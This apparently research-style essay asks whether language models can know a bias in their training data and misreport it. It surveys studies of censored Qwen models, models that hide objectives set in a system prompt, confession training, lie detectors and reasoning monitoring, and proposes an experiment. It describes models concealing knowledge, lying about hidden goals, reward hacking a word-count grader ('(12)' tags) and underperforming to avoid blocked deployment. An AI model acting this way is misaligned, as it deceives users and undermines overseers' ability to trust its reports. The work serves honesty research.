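| Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 mini | 89.8% | 6.1% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, as if another model's answer | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Itself, asked directly | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 6.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Itself, as if another model's answer | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
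| Qwen3-VL-8B | Itself, asked directly | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |

The larger model came within six points of the uncensored judge when the answer it was judging seemed to be someone else's. The smaller one caught nearly all the falsehoods but also flagged 29% of the true answers, so "near the ceiling" describes it less well. Casademunt and colleagues also left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, which are presumably the hardest to judge. Even so, a model that states a falsehood and then marks it as false has information that contradicts its own statement. This is the clearest case so far of a released model whose report differs from what it represents.

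When asked directly whether it had made inaccurate or "biased" statements, the smaller model said yes for a fifth of its false answers and half of its true ones. This is worse than chance, and reversing its replies would have given the right result about 66% of the time. The pattern looks like concealment, but the word "biased" could also explain it. If training has taught the model that the official account of Tiananmen is the unbiased one, it would use that account as its standard and report its accurate answers as biased.

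The censorship may come from pretraining rather than from suppression in post-training. A Qwen model may have read both versions of events many times and repeat the official one because state media is in its corpus, as the Llama models did in Waight and colleagues' experiment. The recovery after unrelated training favours suppression, and pretraining text alone doesn't easily explain refusals. But outsiders can't inspect the developers' training data, so they can't tell how much of each falsehood came from post-training.

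### From history to training data

These experiments come progressively closer to the question. The censored models misstate facts about the world, Cywiński and colleagues' models deny knowing a secret, and the AuditBench models hide tendencies of their own. No published experiment appears to have trained a model to misdescribe its own training data, so the third premise rests on analogy with these experiments.

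The analogy is reasonable in one respect. Training adjusts the probabilities of sentences in the same way whether the sentence is "my corpus was balanced" or "nobody died in the square", so a developer could surely get a model to say either one. Whether the model would still encode the true figure is a separate question, because a model learns facts about its corpus differently from facts about history.

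Thousands of documents state what happened in Tiananmen Square. If a developer trains a model to deny it, the model has already learned the true account well from those documents, and a different prompt can bring it out. But usually no document states what share of a model's own training data favoured nuclear power. The model would have to work out the figure from many texts, and may never do so unless a question requires it. Training the model to answer "balanced" straight away could remove that need, and the training would then have prevented a belief from forming rather than hidden one.

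It would also be harder to show that the model knows about the bias it misreports. Casademunt and colleagues could show that the models knew the truth because they sometimes told it. But models' ordinary statements about their training data tend to be stock phrases, so an occasional "it leaned in favour" could as easily be a guess as an accidental admission.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined a related subject, who made a model, using Tülu 3, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's post-training data, 220 were prompts teaching it who it was. The model learned its maker's name but sometimes also named it as the maker of other companies' models. Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, whose training text runs to December 2023, nine months after Anthropic announced Claude, so it had very probably been trained on text that named Claude's maker.

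This shows that a few scripted answers can teach a model an account of its origins, and that the account easily spreads to questions the script didn't cover. A model trained to call its nuclear articles balanced might likewise call every corpus balanced. The result doesn't show that Tülu 3 was misreporting, because nobody checked whether it still represented the correct maker internally when it named the wrong one.

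A direct test could start with copies of one model that have learned from different mixtures of articles about an invented policy and can state the proportions accurately. Researchers could then train every copy to describe its mixture as even, including some for which this was true, and check whether the copies still answered other questions about the articles differently. If their answers still differed according to their mixtures, the copies would have kept the information and the false descriptions would be misreports. If their answers had become alike, the training would have produced sincere mistakes. Questions about a second invented policy, which the false descriptions did not cover, would show how far the training's effects extended beyond the first.

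The experiment looks affordable, since continued pretraining of a small model would be enough. Its weakness is that the copies might never learn to state the proportions in their training data, which would leave nothing to suppress.

### False accounts that nobody planned

This can happen without a developer intending it. Post-training data contains many stock statements in which an assistant describes itself, and some, such as "I don't have personal opinions", amount to claims of neutrality. At the rate Šekrst measured, that sentence occurs about 146 times in the examples used to fine-tune OLMo 2. This is the same order of magnitude as the 220 prompts in a closely related collection that taught Tülu 3 who made it.

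Whoever chose this sentence may only have wanted a polite way to decline a question about abortion. But a model could generalise from "I have no opinions" to "I have no bias", and then to "my training data was balanced", as Tülu 3 generalised about who makes language models. Whether models do this is an open question.

Such a claim would be a misreport if the model held information that contradicts it, even though nobody meant to deceive anyone.

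Preference training can also teach a model to give a false account, because a rater can see that an answer sounds fair-minded but cannot see the training corpus or what the model represents about it. Šekrst makes the same argument about models that deny being conscious. If the denials were false, the training procedure would not detect it and would keep rewarding them.

In the standard formula for preference training, rewards multiply the odds between two answers. Suppose that a model's reports start out fairly informative about its corpus. The odds that it says "balanced" rather than "skewed" are 4 to 1 if the corpus is balanced and 1 to 4 if it is skewed. Raters prefer the answer "balanced", and their preference multiplies the odds by 100 in both cases.

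| | Says "balanced" before | Says "balanced" after |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus is balanced | 80% | 99.8% |
| Corpus is skewed | 20% | 96.2% |

Before this training, a model with a balanced corpus was four times as likely to answer "balanced" as one with a skewed corpus. Afterwards it is only 1.04 times as likely, so a user learns almost nothing from the answer. The information remains in the odds of that answer, which are now 400 to 1 for the model with the balanced corpus and 25 to 1 for the other, a ratio of 16, the same as before. In this idealised case, preference training has separated the model's report from its representation of the corpus without erasing that representation, and without anybody writing a false sentence. Real training might well erase the difference in odds.

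No published data seem to show how often raters reward claims of neutrality. The nearest evidence is about claims of consciousness in an OLMo 2 model with about a billion weights. When Šekrst asked in a plain question-and-answer format, the share of answers claiming consciousness fell from 25.2% after fine-tuning to 8.0% in the finished version. When the prompt told the model to ignore its guidelines, the share rose from 12% to 76% between the same two stages. She treats this as a sign of a learned policy rather than a belief. A report of neutrality that came from raters' preferences might depend just as much on how the question is put.

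Developers also have a legitimate reason to reward neutral wording, because they want their models to be even-handed. According to Phan and colleagues, efforts to make models politically neutral have mostly targeted overt bias, such as openly taking a side, so subtler bias may remain. If training also rewards a model for describing itself as neutral, its description of itself will become neutral faster than its behaviour does, and the company could truthfully say that it never trained the model to mislead anyone.

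## How a report could be checked

Anyone with a model's training data can check whether the model's report about that data is true. To find out whether a false report is a lie, outsiders mostly have to get the model to give a different answer.

### Training a model to admit mistakes

A developer could train a model to be honest where the truth is easy to check and hope that the honesty carries over to other cases. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) describe one version of this method, called self-report fine-tuning, in *Spilling the Beans*. They collected 385 school-level questions and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two short conversations about each. The model answers correctly in one conversation and incorrectly in the other. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

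The tests were very different from the training. The model worked through a long job with a secret objective in its system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the conversation). In one job, booking flights for a conference, the objective was to book only American Airlines, although this cost far more. The prompt also contained an order to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards, Li and colleagues interrogated the model to find out whether it had a hidden objective and what it was.

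They scored the answers about whether there was an objective with

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where P is the share of admissions that were true and R is the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted to having. The average score was 0 for the original model, which always denied having an objective, and 0.98 for the trained one. To score the second task, the researchers divided each objective into three details and counted a detail if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the job. The original revealed none.

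In a harder version, the prompt also gave the model a decoy, a harmless second objective it could mention if it let slip that it had an objective. The share of true details stayed the same in three of the four jobs, and the trained model mentioned the decoy in 10 to 32% of interrogations.

These results concern the step from B to R. The model had the information it needed because the objective was in its prompt, whereas a corpus skew isn't written anywhere the model can read it. Li and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to objectives that a model learned in training, and that the method works only if the model can put its objective into words. The model also disobeyed its prompt by confessing, and the training made it less obedient in general. It followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this drop in obedience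 contributed to the confessions but wasn't the main cause.

In one follow-up experiment, they chose very hard questions to which the model consistently gave the same wrong answer, so it apparently believed something false. When they trained it to call those answers false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, most of the effect on hidden objectives disappeared. When they trained it to call them true, much of the effect returned. So training a model to state the measured skew of its corpus, when the model doesn't represent that skew, may teach it a fact without making it more candid.

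Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested similar training on Claude models in five situations where the models gave dishonest answers. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. The researchers made the least progress with a model that had learned to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it did so. It was honest in 36% of cases after the fine-tuning, compared with 10% when they changed only the prompt.

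That case most resembles a question about corpus skew, because the model has to describe its own tendencies. In one sample answer, it correctly listed several habits, such as recommending chocolate in recipes where it doesn't belong. It also included general remarks about reward models that any model trained on text about the subject could have produced. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how much information the model has about its own goal, so 36% might be a poor result or close to the best possible.

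### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, in which the model writes a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, judges whether it followed them, and notes any doubts. A grading model rewards the confession only for honesty. Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheats and then admits it gets both rewards.

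OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is apparently a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those.

In another experiment, OpenAI used a grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of given lengths, and it learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have twelve words, which fooled the grader. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

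Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward for a confession. Let t be the probability that the grader accepts a true admission and f the probability that it accepts a false denial. Training favours honesty if

$$t > f.$$

A model that miscounted its words can point to the sentence, and even a weak grader can then check it, so t is high.

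A model reporting on its training data has no evidence to point to. A grader without the corpus, like the raters in preference training, can judge only whether a report sounds plausible. That makes t and f about equal, or f larger if "balanced" sounds more plausible. A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, makes the same objection more generally, saying that a false "this is fine" is as hard to verify as the work it describes. The commenter expects confessions to help with flagrant cheating by early systems, but much less with systems that can predict which falsehoods graders will accept.

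OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. This suggests the model wasn't hiding much, but it also means the tests contained few lies for the training to correct. Some of the improvement may have come from confessions becoming more thorough rather than more honest.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. After it, the model was much more likely to admit misbehavior and count it as a failure, except in a test where it had a reason to underperform because a score above 50% would stop its developers from deploying it. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say why. Confessions were also often less useful than the model's written reasoning for detecting whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer. Confessions therefore seem to work better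 for finding out what a model did than why it did it, and a skew in the training data is one possible reason for a model's behavior.

Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may confess honestly to what people ask about but leave out what nobody thought to ask about. A user who asks about politics might never learn that the corpus contained very little Swahili.

Where a developer puts the honest reporter may also matter. *Split Personality Training* (2026) keeps it in a removable adapter, as Shenoy and colleagues do, so training the reporter can't change the model's ordinary behaviour. Wang and colleagues instead tried to train an honest persona into the model's own weights. This worked no better than general honesty training, and the persona still sometimes lied about the things the ordinary assistant lied about.

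### How far candour spreads

These methods train a model on questions with known answers and rely on it to be candid about the rest. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested a related kind of transfer in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to recognise their own lies, using half of the types of lie in their collection, and tested them on the other half. The score was the probability that a model rates a random lie as more suspicious than a random true answer, where guessing gives 0.5. The score rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, hardly better than prompting without fine-tuning.

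Before the fine-tuning, models detected lies better when the prompt attributed the lies to another AI. The censored Qwen models that Casademunt and colleagues studied were also better at judging their own answers when the answers seemed to come from another model. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one of their settings, models chose an option because it had a star next to it, then gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the star, though they may not have been concealing anything.

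This could also explain why the training by Li and colleagues transferred so much better. Their model's objective was in its prompt, so training only had to get the model to disclose it, whereas a model that reports a skew in its training data must first work out what the skew is. The detectors may also have failed partly because people can't agree on what counts as a lie. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels on review.

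Models that confess more readily may also confess to things that aren't true. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a control model with no implanted behaviour, which still produced a specific, sinister-sounding confession whose details depended largely on the question. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked an unmodified Llama 3.3 70B about traits that other researchers had trained into copies of it. The unmodified model claimed to have four of these traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, in 17.5 to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%.

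Cooney and colleagues count these as false confessions because nobody had trained the model to have the traits. Some may be true anyway, since ordinary language models invent citations. The same ambiguity affects the admission "my training data was biased". Every corpus is biased relative to some reference point, so the admission is informative only if it includes the direction of the bias.

### Reading the model's reasoning

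Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes in its reasoning that most of the articles were in favour and then answers "balanced", a reader can see the misreport. Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning this way to verify the hidden beliefs of 13 test models. They considered this necessary because, in most of the seven families of existing test models they had examined, they found little evidence of the belief that the models were supposed to be lying about.

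However, reasoning that doesn't mention the corpus proves nothing, because a model that has learned "my training data was balanced" as a stock phrase can produce it without reasoning. The method may also be getting weaker, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than before.

### Comparing the report with the data

Documents can be counted without relying on the model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* found that, in a sample of OLMo 3's pretraining text, 64% of the documents that took a political side were left-leaning. Correcting for the documents that the classifier missed in its two validation tests raises this to between 66 and 69%. If OLMo 3 reported that about two thirds of the documents that took a side leaned left, its report would match the count, but a report of an even split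 would contradict it.

If the training corpus is closed, only the developer can compare the model's report with counts from the corpus. Outsiders can't use the model's answers in place of those counts, because post-training may have changed which way the answers lean.

Developers aren't steadily disclosing more. *What Carries Forward?*, from October 2026, scored the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 requirements. From one release to the next in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. DeepSeek's scores fell from 6 to 3. The first Llama report named its data sources and gave their proportions, but later ones did not.

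| | Releases | Average score out of 24 | Give the mix of languages | Give the mix of domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights only | 27 | 5.19 | 2 | 0 |
| Training data and code largely open | 14 | 16.07 | 0 | 3 |

None of the open releases met the language requirement, which is strict. A release can fail it even though anyone could download the text and count the languages, so an open corpus is more useful for checking a report than the score suggests. The study doesn't cover models available only through a company's own service, and a self-report would be most useful for those.

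The EU's AI Act requires providers to publish summaries of their training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. Providers of models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish theirs. The template requires the main datasets and types of source, and a list of the largest web domains that the provider scraped. This list could show which newspapers are in a corpus, but the template doesn't cover viewpoints.

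American procurement rules deal with political neutrality more directly, but they concern a model's answers. An executive order of July 2025 tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The White House budget office issued guidance on applying it in December 2025. The order forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. It doesn't clearly cover a skew that a model picked up from web text without anyone intending it. Vendors can also meet the transparency requirement with documents such as system prompts and evaluations, so an agency may never learn what was in the training data. The rules give companies a commercial reason to sell models that appear neutral, and a model that describes itself as neutral may help, even if the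 description is false.

### An experiment that could answer the question

The design below is this reference's own proposal. It extends the simpler tests suggested earlier from one or two invented policies to many subjects, and it rewards some models for reporting the opposite of the truth.

1. Invent 40 subjects, such as a tax that doesn't exist, so that the model can't have read about them elsewhere. Write articles for and against each.
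2. Continue the pretraining of a small open model to make ten pairs of twins. If 80% of one twin's articles support the tax, 20% of the other's do. Choose the direction at random for each subject, so that a stock answer is right only half the time. Add a few extra subjects with an even split, to catch false admissions.
3. Give the twins opposite skews of other kinds as well, such as the language of the articles or the sex of the people in them.
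4. Train all the twins on ordinary text and ordinary assistant examples, so that the slanted articles aren't the last thing they learn.
5. Ask each twin which way its articles leaned, before any training on such reports.
6. Make three copies of each twin, and train them on questions about 20 of the subjects. Reward the first copy for true reports, the second for stating the reverse of the truth, and the third for always answering "balanced".
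7. Test every copy on the other 20 subjects, and on kinds of skew that the rewards never covered.

The measure of a report is how much it depends on the corpus:

$$T = P(\text{“in favour”} \mid \text{corpus in favour}) - P(\text{“in favour”} \mid \text{corpus against}).$$

T is 1 if the reports always follow the corpus, 0 if they are the same whatever the corpus contained, and −1 if they always state the reverse. Twenty models and 20 test subjects give 400 reports for each kind of training. If the true T were zero, the measured T would fall within about 0.10 of zero 95% of the time. That range would be wider if each model's answers resembled one another.

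Rewarding the reverse of the truth tests for detection, even though no developer would want that answer. A model needs information about which way the articles leaned to reverse the truth reliably about a new subject, but it can learn to answer "balanced" without any information about its corpus. A model with no information about the lean would have a T of about zero, so a value far below zero would be strong evidence of detection.

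A reversed report wouldn't prove that the model was lying, because the model might have learned to use "in favour" to mean "against". The researchers would therefore ask indirect questions that the rewards never covered, such as how many of ten randomly chosen articles would support the tax. If those answers still followed the corpus while the direct reports reversed it, the model would be contradicting its own information. If both sets of answers were reversed, the model would still have the information, but it would be unclear which version to call its belief.

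The experiment also needs an outsider, a copy of the starting model that wasn't trained on the slanted articles. It would read several hundred of a twin's ordinary answers about the invented subjects and guess the direction of the skew. In one version, preference training would first make the twin's answers more balanced, so that they gave the outsider little evidence of the skew. If the twin could still report the skew, it would be using information that its answers don't reveal.

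| Result on the test subjects | What it would support |
|---|---|
| T is near zero after every kind of training | These models can't use any trace of the skew, so their false reports are mistakes |
| True reports follow the corpus, but no better than the outsider's guesses | The models can report the skew, but anyone who reads their answers could too |
| True reports follow the corpus better than the outsider's guesses | The models detect the skew from information that their answers don't reveal |
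| Reports reverse the truth, while indirect answers follow the corpus | Yes: training made the models detect the skew and misreport it |
| Reports say "balanced", while indirect answers follow the corpus | Yes, and with a falsehood that a developer might actually choose |
| Reports say "balanced", and indirect answers no longer follow the corpus | The training replaced the information, so the models are sincerely wrong |

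A result that held for new subjects but not for new kinds of skew would support the same answer only for the kinds of skew the models had practised on. Such a result seems quite likely, given what Hopkins and colleagues found.

The researchers should also separately analyse the true-report copies whose indirect answers already followed the corpus before the rewards began. A copy that doesn't represent the skew at the start would be learning answers by rote. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, training on correct admissions that contradicted the model's belief did little for its honesty.

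A strong skew in forty invented subjects is much easier to learn than a slight one across a whole corpus, and small models may lack an ability that larger ones have. A positive result would show that a model can detect a skew and misreport it, but a negative result would apply only to models of that size, and someone would have to repeat the experiment on larger ones.
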